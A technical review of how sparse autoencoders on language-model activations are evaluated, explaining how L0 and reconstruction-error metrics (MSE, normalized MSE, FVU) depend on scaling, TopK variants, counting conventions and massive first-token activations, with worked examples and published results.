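In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom (2024) released one of the first public suites of SAEs, twelve in all, each trained at a different depth with the same L1 coefficient of 0.00008. L0 rose from 12.2 for the first SAE to 71.1 for the tenth, then fell to between 50 and 60 for the last two. Bloom credits Georg Lang with the explanation that activation norms increase with depth, and that the squared error grows quadratically with the norm while the L1 term grows linearly, so a fixed coefficient has a weaker effect on sparsity in later layers.

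That argument is right for a plain squared error, but Bloom lists the objective only as "MSE". If the code divided the error by the variance, the sparsity pressure would have increased with depth, and something else must have raised L0. Variance explained also fell from 99.2% in the first SAE to 92.1% in the tenth, even though the tenth used almost six times as many latents. Deeper activations were probably harder to describe with a few directions, regardless of the penalty. Another early experimenter trained SAEs on several layers at once and saw an L0 near 100 in some layers and near 10 in others.

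### Equal scale, unequal L0

L0 can still differ between sites after their activations are scaled to the same mean norm. The April 2024 notes show this in a table of results from a one-layer and a four-layer model. Every SAE had 131,072 latents and trained for 200,000 steps on activations scaled by the same rule.

| Site | $\lambda$ | L0 | L1 total | Normalized MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
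| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, MLP | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
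| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

At $\lambda = 5$, L0 is 38.7, 69.9 and 33.2 at the three sites. L0 is also more sensitive to $\lambda$ in the four-layer model, where raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 divides it by 9 or 10 at both sites, compared with about 5 in the one-layer model. Scaling fixes the penalty on a unit of latent activity relative to a unit of squared error, but the number of latents that reduce the loss at that penalty depends on the activations. The SAE uses few latents when a few directions capture most of an activation. It uses many when the content is spread over many components just above the cutoff, and a small increase in the penalty can then switch a lot of them off.

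An unexamined input scale can also affect what the latents represent, because it changes L0. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 affects which features an SAE learns as well as how well it reconstructs its input. When L0 is too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and when L0 is too high, it finds degenerate solutions that also mix features. As an example of the first failure, suppose two perpendicular directions usually occur together at equal strength. If the SAE can use only one latent for both, a latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the pair perfectly, while one that matches either direction misses half of the squared length. An SAE whose penalty is too heavy because of an unnoticed scale factor could fail in this way, and its latents might still look reasonable.

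### What TopK removes and what remains

Setting $k$ directly avoids the search for a coefficient that gives the target L0, which can fail even over a wide range of coefficients. Naihin and Stambler aimed for an L0 of 80 with JumpReLU SAEs and tried coefficients spanning more than a 30-fold range, but L0 was still in the thousands after 50 million training tokens. They suggest that JumpReLU needs a much longer training schedule.

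TopK removes the coefficient that trades error against sparsity. Multiplying the data and the biases by $\alpha$ multiplies every latent's score by $\alpha$, so the same $k$ latents have the highest scores. The auxiliary loss that TopK SAEs commonly use to revive inactive latents is a squared error, like the main loss, so its relative weight (typically 1/32, according to Bussmann and colleagues) needs no adjustment for scale, though the fixed learning rate still does.

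BatchTopK is also unaffected by a constant that multiplies the whole dataset, but it is sensitive to differences in norm between tokens. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act as penalties for using another latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In BatchTopK, all tokens therefore share the same pool of latent slots, and tokens with larger activations tend to get more of them because their scores are larger.

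A batch of two tokens might have activations that point in the same direction, with the second ten times as long as the first. Ignoring biases, if three latents score 5, 3 and 1 on the first token, they score 50, 30 and 10 on the second. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps two latents on each token. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the batch, 50, 30, 10 and 5, so the second token gets three latents and the first gets one. Dataset-wide scaling can't change this allocation. Per-token normalization would make the two sets of scores equal and give each token two latents.

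Naihin and Stambler looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 80$ on 500 million tokens from layer 18. One SAE used the ordinary score, which grows in proportion to the length of the activation. The others used a score based on the angle between the activation $x_c$ (after subtracting the decoder bias) and the latent's encoder direction $w_i$:

$$s_i(x) = e^b\,\|x_c\|^a \cos(x_c, w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

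With $a = 1$, the first term of the score is proportional to the norm, and with $a = 0$ the score does not depend on the norm. When all latents shared one exponent, training settled on $a \approx 0.26$, so a tenfold increase in norm multiplies the first term by about 1.8 instead of 10.

They next matched latents between the ordinary SAE and an angle-based one by direction and by the tokens on which they were active. The ordinary SAE had 55,789 unmatched latents, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the highest norms, compared with 57% for the angle-based SAE's unmatched latents. On tokens where the angle-based SAE's unmatched latents were active, the ordinary SAE used 328 latents per token and the angle-based SAE used 122, although both had an average budget of 80. Those tokens are a selected group, so 328 is not an estimate of L0 for high-norm tokens in general,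 but together with the 86% it is good evidence that high-norm tokens take up a disproportionate share of the ordinary SAE's budget.

The angle-based score also raised accuracy when a single latent had to classify text, from 0.667 to about 0.81, while overall reconstruction stayed almost the same. The reason for this gain is less clear. Under per-token TopK, the norm multiplies every latent's score on a token equally, so it barely affects which latents are selected. Yet in shorter runs the angle-based score still raised accuracy by 0.071 with TopK, compared with 0.118 with BatchTopK. Naihin and Stambler attribute the remaining gain to differences in the lengths of the encoder's rows, but equalizing those lengths lowered TopK accuracy from 0.731 to 0.645. The ordinary TopK SAE is also a weak baseline, because about 92% of its latents had stopped activating.

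BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold after training, which adds another dependence on scale. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this threshold stops the latents active on one input from depending on the rest of the batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate it by averaging the smallest positive latent value from each of several batches. During training, each batch averages exactly $k$ active latents per token, but nothing enforces this afterwards. L0 can move away from $k$ on new text or with activations of a different size, so authors should measure it with the threshold in place instead of quoting $k$.

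### How L0 is counted

Even for a fixed SAE, L0 depends on what counts as an active latent and which tokens are included in the average. Rescaling the latents doesn't change the number of values above zero, but it can change the number above a cutoff of 1. In the earlier folding example, the same latent had a value of 0.4 before folding and 4 afterwards, so a cutoff of 1 would count it only after folding. For AbsTopK, a variant that keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, latents can be negative, so L0 should count all nonzero values instead of only those above zero.

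Counting every positive value also makes L0 sensitive to latents that contribute almost nothing. Anthropic's April notes mention cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the error and the L1 total by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This is probably because a latent with a value of 0.01 adds as much to L0 as one with a value of 10. Small differences in L0 between two SAEs may therefore be weak evidence about how many latents are useful.

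*The L0 of the SAE does not quite match*, a question from Gemma Scope user ShayanShamsi, shows how several of these choices can combine. ShayanShamsi ran an SAE with a published L0 of 68 on one 83-token text. The first token had 5,245 active latents and the other 82 had about 105 on average, so including the first token raises the average to 167. ShayanShamsi counted only values above 1, so counting all positive values would have given the same result or a higher one.

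Two differences probably account for most of the gap. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the opening marker both in training and when measuring L0, so a first token like this one would not have entered their average. The user also ran the SAE on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, although it was trained on the base version. Google replied on the same page that the result was expected, because the chat models generally have larger activation norms and so more latents fire. The SAE's thresholds stay fixed while its inputs grow. For example, suppose a latent has a bias of −1 and a threshold of 2. If the activation's dot product with the latent's encoder direction is 2.5, the latent stays off, since 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the activation becomes one and a half times as long, the dot product rises to 3.75 and the latent turns on, since 3.75 − 1 = 2.75.

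When the average includes the first token, L0 also depends on the length of the text. If the first token has 5,245 active latents and the others average 105, including it raises L0 by about 5 on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the length that Lieberum and colleagues used for evaluation. It would raise L0 by about 40 on sequences of 128 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments of Bussmann and colleagues. In the BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, however, including the opening marker lowered the average because it had some of the fewest active latents.

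## Reading reconstruction error: raw MSE, normalized MSE and variance explained

Most reports give a reconstruction error alongside L0. The same error can appear as 400 in one paper and 0.04 in another because researchers scale the activations differently and divide the error by different quantities. A reader who knows a few facts about the activations can convert most of these numbers into one another.

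### Four formulas

Every version starts from the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, averaged over tokens. If each activation has $n$ entries and $\mu$ is the mean vector of the dataset, the four common versions are

$$S = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2, \qquad \frac{S}{n}, \qquad \frac{S}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{S}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2}$$

$S$ is the sum of the squared errors over the entries of the activation, and $S/n$ is their average. Both are called MSE. For example, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines MSE as the sum, while the built-in MSE functions of common machine-learning libraries return the average.

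The two ratios have no units. Dividing the MSE by the mean squared norm, $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2$, compares the SAE with a baseline that always outputs the zero vector. Dividing it by the variance, which gives FVU, compares the SAE with a baseline that always outputs $\mu$. "Normalized MSE" can refer to either ratio, and "variance explained" may mean 1 minus either one, although only FVU involves a variance.

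FVU has no upper limit. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), which uses FVU to compare errors on different representations, notes that FVU exceeds 1 whenever the squared error is larger than the variance of the data. Variance explained is then negative.

### One SAE, six numbers

In a hypothetical example, an SAE reconstructs activations with 768 entries. The activations have a mean squared norm of 10,000, their mean vector has a squared norm of 6,000, and the SAE's squared error is 400 per token. The variance is the mean squared norm minus the squared norm of the mean vector, or 10,000 − 6,000 = 4,000.

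| Reported quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, summed over entries | 400 | 400 |
| Squared error, averaged over entries | 400 / 768 | 0.52 |
| Summed error after scaling to mean squared norm 768 | 400 × 768 / 10,000 | 30.7 |
| Summed error after scaling to mean squared norm 1 | 400 / 10,000 | 0.04 |
| "Variance explained", uncentered | 1 − 400 / 10,000 | 96% |
| Variance explained, centered | 1 − 400 / 4,000 | 90% |

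The 30.7 figure uses the scaling rule printed in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and the 0.04 figure uses the rule of Lieberum and colleagues. Anthropic's April 2024 rule, which fixes the mean norm instead of the mean squared norm, would raise the 30.7 slightly, to 31.0 if the standard deviation of the norms were a tenth of their mean.

Three measures equal 0.04 here: the summed error in activations scaled to a mean squared norm of 1, the per-entry error in activations scaled to a mean squared norm of 768, and the uncentered ratio in any units. They agree because scaling to a fixed mean squared norm already includes the division used in the uncentered ratio. The FVU is 0.10, so a reader who takes a scaled MSE of 0.04 to mean that 4% of the variance is unexplained will understate the unexplained share by a factor of 2.5.

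Squaring also makes errors look small. The error vector has a typical length of 20, the square root of 400, compared with 100 for the activation. An SAE that "explains 96%" therefore has an error about a fifth as long as the activation, and nearly a third as long as the activation's typical distance from the mean, which is about 63.

Some papers also report cosine similarity, which can look even better than these measures. If the angle between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ has cosine $c$, the squared error on that token is at least $(1-c^2)\,\|x\|^2$, whatever the length of $\hat{x}$. A cosine of 0.98 therefore corresponds to an uncentered score of 96% at best. Cosine similarity also ignores errors in length. An SAE that shrank every activation by a fifth, with $\hat{x} = 0.8x$, would have a cosine of 1 but an uncentered score of 96%.

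### Converting between centered and uncentered scores

The two ratios have the same numerator, so only the share of the mean squared norm that belongs to the mean vector separates them. Call that share $\rho$:

$$\rho = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{FVU} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{S}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2}$$

This follows from the identity used earlier for scaling, that the mean squared norm equals the squared norm of the mean plus the variance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on synthetic data with known underlying directions, writes the denominator of its explained variance as $\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2$.

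In the example, $\rho$ is 0.6, so FVU is 2.5 times the uncentered ratio. The table shows what an uncentered score of 96% corresponds to at other values of $\rho$.

| Share of the mean squared norm in the mean vector, $\rho$ | Uncentered score | Centered score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 94.3% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.96 | 96% | 0% |

In the last row, the SAE has learned only a constant, which it can store in $b_{\text{dec}}$ without using any latents. The uncentered score counts that constant in full. In the worked example, an SAE with an L0 of zero that always outputs $\mu$ would score 60% uncentered and 0% centered. An SAE that always outputs zeros would score 0% uncentered and −150% centered. The centered version is the better measure of what the latents contribute, and it is the only one that should be called "variance explained". Confusion between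 the two has affected the score of at least one released SAE.

Because $\rho$ depends on the activations, not the SAE, anyone with access to the model can measure it and convert a published score. $\rho$ must be measured on the same tokens as the published score, since a few unusual tokens can change both the mean vector and the mean squared norm.

Two SAEs tested on the same activations rank in the same order with either denominator. Suppose a second SAE has a squared error of 300, giving it an uncentered score of 97% and a centered score of 92.5%. Its gain over the first SAE is 1 percentage point uncentered and 2.5 points centered, but the unexplained share falls by a quarter in both cases. Comparing unexplained shares is therefore safer than comparing percentages explained.

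Some papers use a third version of variance explained that is centered twice. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* both compute

$$1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the entries. The numerator is the variance of the error instead of its mean square, so it leaves out any error that is the same on every token:

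$$\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j-\hat{x}_j) = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}[x-\hat{x}]\|^2$$

If 100 of the 400 units of squared error in the example came from a constant offset, this formula would give 92.5% instead of 90%. The formula can only raise the score. The difference should be close to zero on data like the training data, because training adjusts $b_{\text{dec}}$ to remove the average error. The difference matters more when researchers apply an SAE to a different model or kind of text, where the mean activation may have shifted and a constant offset is a likely failure.

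### Ratio of averages or average of ratios

FVU divides one average by another. An alternative is to compute the ratio for each token and then average the ratios:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x-\mu\|^2}\right]$$

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which presents a method for making SAE latents more stable between training runs, defines FVU in the usual way, as a ratio of averages. The average of ratios is harder to interpret because it is not a fraction of the total variance. It weights every token equally, whereas the ratio of averages weights each token by its squared distance from the mean.

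To continue the example, let half the tokens have a squared distance of 1,000 from the mean and the other half 7,000, for an average of 4,000. Three SAEs all have an average squared error of 400 but distribute it differently:

| Error on near tokens | Error on far tokens | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 550 | 90% explained | 83.6% explained |
| 100 | 700 | 90% explained | 90% explained |
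| 50 | 750 | 90% explained | 92.1% explained |

Averaging the ratios lowers variance explained if the SAE is relatively worse at reconstructing tokens near the mean, and raises it if the SAE is relatively better at them. The first case is probably more common, because training on raw squared error puts the most weight on the largest activations. In most layers of GPT-2 Small, the first token of a text has an activation more than ten times as long as the others, and Gao and colleagues found that this token was by far the easiest to reconstruct in relative terms.

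The average of ratios is also sensitive to single tokens, because a token's denominator can be close to zero. A token very close to the mean, with a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 100, has a ratio of 100. One such token in a sample of 1,000 raises the average by 0.1, which equals the entire FVU in the example.

Another variant computes FVU for each entry of the activation and averages the results. Entries that barely vary then count as much as entries that vary a lot, so the effect resembles whitening.

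### Which mean

The baseline in FVU is a constant vector, and authors can estimate it from the evaluation tokens, from the training data or from each batch. For any constant vector $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-c\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|^2 + \|\mu-c\|^2$$

The mean of the evaluation tokens is therefore the choice of $c$ that gives the smallest denominator and the lowest variance explained. If the training data have a different mean, using it instead makes the SAE look better. In the example, if the two means differ by a vector of squared length 500, the denominator rises from 4,000 to 4,500 and the score rises from 90% to 91.1%. The uncentered score sets $c$ to the zero vector, which raises the denominator by the full 6,000, to 10,000.

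In their formula, Brzozowski and Chung call $\mu$ "the mean activation". They train on The Pile and evaluate on OpenWebText, and the formula doesn't specify which dataset to compute $\mu$ from. The choice probably has little effect on the score, because both are broad collections of English text.

By contrast, using a separate mean for each batch lowers variance explained. A batch's mean lies closer to its own activations than the true mean does, so the measured variance is too small. For $B$ activations drawn at random, it is on average $1 - 1/B$ times the true variance. With 4,096 activations the effect is negligible, but with eight it reduces the denominator in the example from 4,000 to 3,500 and variance explained from 90% to about 88.6%. If a batch contains neighbouring tokens from a single text, their activations resemble one another and the measured variance falls further.

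*FineScope* (Bhattacharyya, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the batch version of FVU as a training loss. The method trains SAEs on several layers of a language model, then uses their latents to select text for fine-tuning. The loss takes the mean over the mini-batch, and they use it to make errors comparable across layers and activation scales. The listed batch size is 8. If each item in the batch is one activation, as their description of sequence-level vectors suggests, their FVU values are about 14% higher than values computed around a dataset mean.

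They also expect the division to make the weights on their other loss terms easier to transfer between layers. That holds for their auxiliary loss, which they divide by the same variance, but not for their L1 penalty, as the earlier comparison of loss forms showed. Because they sum the L1 penalty over the batch, doubling the batch size also doubles the penalty relative to the error.

Gao and colleagues compute one normalization constant at the start of training and use it throughout. This leaves the relative weight of the tokens unchanged, whereas dividing by each batch's variance gives extra weight to batches whose activations happen to be similar to one another.

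### Normalized space or original space

Dataset-wide scaling cancels out of every ratio, but per-token normalization does not, because it makes every token count equally and so removes the extra weight that errors on long activations have in the original space.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of tokens with norm 50 and norm 150, and the SAE's squared error is 8% of the squared norm on the short ones and 2% on the long ones. In the normalized space, the average error is 5%. In the original space, the squared errors for one token of each length are 200 and 450, which is 650 out of a total squared norm of 25,000, or 2.6%. The same SAE therefore has an uncentered score of 95% in the normalized space and 97.4% in the original space. The original space gives the higher score whenever the SAE's relative error is smaller on long activations.

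The normalized MSE of Gao and colleagues is a good example of a measure with a stated space and a stated baseline. They measure the error after their per-token normalization, then divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. Write $y$ for the normalized activation and $\bar{y}$ for the mean of all such activations. Since every $y$ has length one, the baseline error is simply $1 - \|\bar{y}\|^2$, and

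$$\text{normalized MSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-\hat{y}\|^2}{1-\|\bar{y}\|^2}$$

If $\bar{y}$ had length 0.6, the baseline error would be 0.64, and a squared error of 0.064 would give a normalized MSE of 0.10. This measure is the FVU of the normalized activations. Lieberum and colleagues treat their own FVU as the same quantity under another name. The formulas match, but the values can differ because Lieberum and colleagues scale by a single constant, which cancels, while Gao and colleagues scale each token by a different amount. Converting one into the other requires the error and norm of each token, which papers seldom publish.

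There are reasons to measure reconstruction error in either the normalized or the original space. The normalized space is closer to what the model's layers receive after LayerNorm, and Gao and colleagues think one of the main effects of normalizing is to reduce the weight of first tokens. A score in the original space measures the error in the vector that researchers put back into the model when they splice in the reconstruction.

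The label "normalized MSE" does not specify how the activations were scaled before the error was measured. *ProtSAE* (2025), which trains SAEs on a model of protein sequences, cites Gao and colleagues and defines normalized MSE as the SAE's MSE divided by the MSE of the mean. This definition gives the baseline but not the scaling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) gives the scaling with its result, reporting a normalized MSE of 0.129 on "centered and unit-normalized" activations with 32 of 4,096 latents active. That result is not directly comparable to an FVU of 0.129 on raw activations, where the longest vectors would have counted most.

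### Choosing a measure that survives rescaling

Sharma (2026) explains in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* why a ratio is a better main metric than raw error. The study trains an SAE with 8,192 latents on activations from an image classifier that recognises aircraft. Each image yields one 768-entry activation for each of the 49 positions in a 7-by-7 grid. Sharma subtracts the mean of the training activations but does not rescale them, so the raw error depends on an arbitrary scale. He therefore relies on variance explained, which is 0.9978 on the test images.

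Subtracting the mean first also makes the mean squared norm and the variance nearly equal, because $\mu$ is then close to zero. The centered and uncentered formulas therefore give almost the same score, so a reader doesn't have to know which one Sharma used.

The 0.9978 is still hard to interpret without an L0. Sharma's loss penalizes the average latent value rather than the sum, with a coefficient of 0.01. If the MSE is also an average over entries, the equivalent coefficient for a summed error and a summed penalty is $0.01 \times 768 / 8{,}192$, or about 0.0009. The latents that Sharma examines reach values around 0.7 or 0.8, so this penalty is very light unless the decoder columns are unusually long. It may have left many latents active on each image patch.

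### Why the best score may belong to the easiest activations

Normalizing the error puts different models on a common scale, but some models' activations are still harder to reconstruct than others. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and found that, with the number of active latents fixed at 32, SAEs on larger models needed more total latents to reach the same normalized MSE. An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 on a large model may therefore be better than one with an FVU of 0.15 on a small model.

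Their fitted formula for GPT-4 gives an idea of how far the limits can lie from zero. It splits the normalized error into a part that shrinks as the SAE gets wider and a part that depends only on the number of active latents, $k$. The second part is

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

which is about 0.20 for $k = 32$ and 0.18 for $k = 128$. Within the range they tested, then, SAEs behave as if at least a fifth of the variance will stay unexplained at $k = 32$, regardless of width. The formula can't hold for unlimited widths, but someone who compared an 80% score on GPT-4 with a 95% score on a small model would be comparing the models at least as much as the SAEs.

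Gao and colleagues suggest that some components of activations have little structure, so an SAE can barely compress them. To test this, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 Small. Doubling the number of latents removes about 3% of the reducible error on noise and about 16% on GPT-2's activations. If one model's activations contain more such noise than another's, its SAEs will score worse even when they capture the meaningful part equally well.

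In the same experiments, tokens later in a text were also harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, perhaps because the residual stream has accumulated more information by then. Shorter sequences should therefore give better scores even if nothing else differs. Gao and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens, while Lieberum and colleagues evaluated on sequences of 1,024.

Normalized MSE can also mislead when comparing layers of a single model. In GPT-2 Small, it got worse with depth until the last two layers, where it improved. But when Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with their reconstructions, the damage to the model's predictions kept growing with depth, even in those last two layers.

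Lieberum and colleagues found a similar mismatch between sites. FVU was roughly the same for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but splicing in a residual stream SAE consistently raised the model's loss more than splicing in either of the others. They suggest this is because a single attention or MLP layer contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream. A 10% error in that contribution is a much smaller error in the stream, whereas a 10% error in the stream itself affects the entire input to later layers.

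FVU can also make an SAE look worse than the increase in the model's loss does. When they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to the chat version, the loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat version, but FVU made the transfer look less successful. They tentatively suggest that fine-tuning adds some chat-specific features that account for variance but have little effect on next-token prediction.

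FVU pools variance across all directions in the activation space. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction can account for nearly all of that variance, so an SAE can have an excellent FVU while reconstructing the rest of the activation poorly.

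## When a few tokens or one direction dominate the variance

In many language models, a few tokens in each text have activations with norms tens to thousands of times those of the other tokens. These activations point in nearly the same direction, so that direction can account for most of the variance.

### Massive activations and the first token

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 or more times the median. In one layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 entries met this definition, all in the same two dimensions and on either the first token or the first full stop or line break. Massive activations appeared only on the first token in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, but also on words such as "and"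 and "of" in Mixtral-8x7B. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, a forum post about GPT-2, locates the largest one in dimension 447, where it reaches about 3,000 only at the first position.

The first token can attend only to itself, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that this map turns first tokens toward one particular direction. An early MLP then amplifies that direction, and its output grows with the square of the input's component along it. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the resulting huge values persist until a layer near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign.

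In the seven Llama and Qwen models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026) also attributes the effect to the restriction on attention rather than to the meaning of the opening marker. How the amplification works is less settled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models, and that a single entry of the MLP's input controls whether the large values appear.

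### How one direction comes to hold the variance

Take the earlier example in which 1% of tokens have norm 100 and the rest have norm 1. Suppose the long activations all point along a unit vector $u$, while the short ones point in many directions and average to zero. The mean activation is then $0.01 \times 100\,u = u$, and the variance along $u$ is

$$0.01 \times (100-1)^2 + 0.99 \times (0-1)^2 = 99$$

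The short activations add 0.99 to the variance, spread over all directions, so $u$ accounts for about 99% of the total. If only 0.1% of tokens had long activations, $u$ would still account for 91%.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a related bound for the uncentered activations of one text. If $c$ is the squared norm of the first token divided by the total squared norm of the others, at least $c/(c+1)$ of the text's total squared norm lies along a single direction. For a text of 128 tokens whose first activation is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this lower bound is 99.99%. When they removed one MLP's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, that token's norm stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the activations did not become concentrated in one direction.

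FVU subtracts the mean, so the relevant direction is the first principal component (PC1) of the centered activations. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, ranges from 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers of ten models. The share depends heavily on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it rises from 10% after the first layer to 93% after the fourth, then falls to 45% shortly before the end. In untrained copies of the model, it stays at about 4% or 5% across layers.

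### Splitting the error

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ and four times as many latents as dimensions. For each model, they used five million activations from Wikipedia articles cut into texts of at most 128 tokens. They included activations from the first tokens and opening markers but excluded those from padding.

To score an SAE, they split each error vector into its component along PC1 and the remainder. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. Let $S$ be the mean squared error, $V$ the variance, and $s$ the share of $S$ that lies along PC1. The FVU outside PC1, which they call content FVU, is then

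$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} = \frac{(1-s)\,S}{(1-w_1)\,V} = \frac{1-s}{1-w_1}\;\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}$$

In their SAEs, $s$ was below 0.3% because PC1 is easy to reconstruct, so the ratio of the two scores is almost exactly $1/(1-w_1)$. When PC1 holds 99% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.99$), the FVU on the remaining variance is about 100 times the reported FVU.

They report both scores for nine of the ten models, including these six:

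| Model | Variance in PC1 | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 30.6 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.92% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.58% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

The Qwen SAEs have the best overall score of the nine and the worst score outside PC1. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs explain the least variance overall, but they explain a larger share of the variance outside PC1 than the Qwen or Llama SAEs.

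This problem mostly affects comparisons between models, layers or sets of tokens. For two SAEs tested on identical activations, $w_1$ is the same, so the overall score still ranks them correctly as long as both reconstruct PC1 well, but the differences look tiny. For example, a training change described below raised variance explained in Qwen-2.5-7B from 99.96% to 99.98%, which corresponds to removing a third of the error outside PC1.

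Two versions of the same model can differ for this reason. The image model DINOv2 produces high-norm activations on some image patches, and a later version adds extra tokens, called "registers", that serve the same role as those patches. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share of the variance fell from 96% in the original to 4% in the version with registers. Variance explained fell from 98.7% to 57%, although the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 rose only from 34% to 44%. Language models may change in the same way. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with an extra normalization step after each attention and MLP block, the largest activation value fell from 3,818 to 520 without making predictions worse.

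### Why the dominant direction also uses up latents

PC1 also affects which latents an SAE learns. If PC1 is the direction $(1, 0)$ and the activation is $(6, 0)$, one latent pointing along $(1, 0)$ can reconstruct it at strength 6. Two latents pointing along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each at strength 5, can also reconstruct it, because their sideways parts cancel. The L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, with a total strength of 6 instead of 10. TopK does not favour the single latent if both solutions fit within $k$, so different training runs learn different combinations.

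On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on partial matches to PC1. Removing any one of these latents upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so they look very important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Adding a size penalty to the TopK loss raised the share of the top 50 with a close match from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed L0 and reconstruction by less than 1%. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the penalty constrains size, which TopK does not.

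### The audit of released SAEs

Delisle and Tan also computed both scores for public SAEs, using up to 100,000 activations per SAE from texts of at most 128 tokens in most cases. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, 98.8 for Qwen-Scope on unfiltered tokens, and between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs.

The low ratios are largely because of preprocessing. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the audit followed the releases' own rule and excluded opening markers, closing markers and padding. The OpenAI SAEs use the per-token normalization of Gao and colleagues, which gives the first token's activation vector the same length as any other token's. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio was 1.03 in the normalized space and 10.9 in the original space. A user who splices the SAE into GPT-2 works in the original space, so the lower ratio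 is more relevant to the published score than to the vectors that reach the model.

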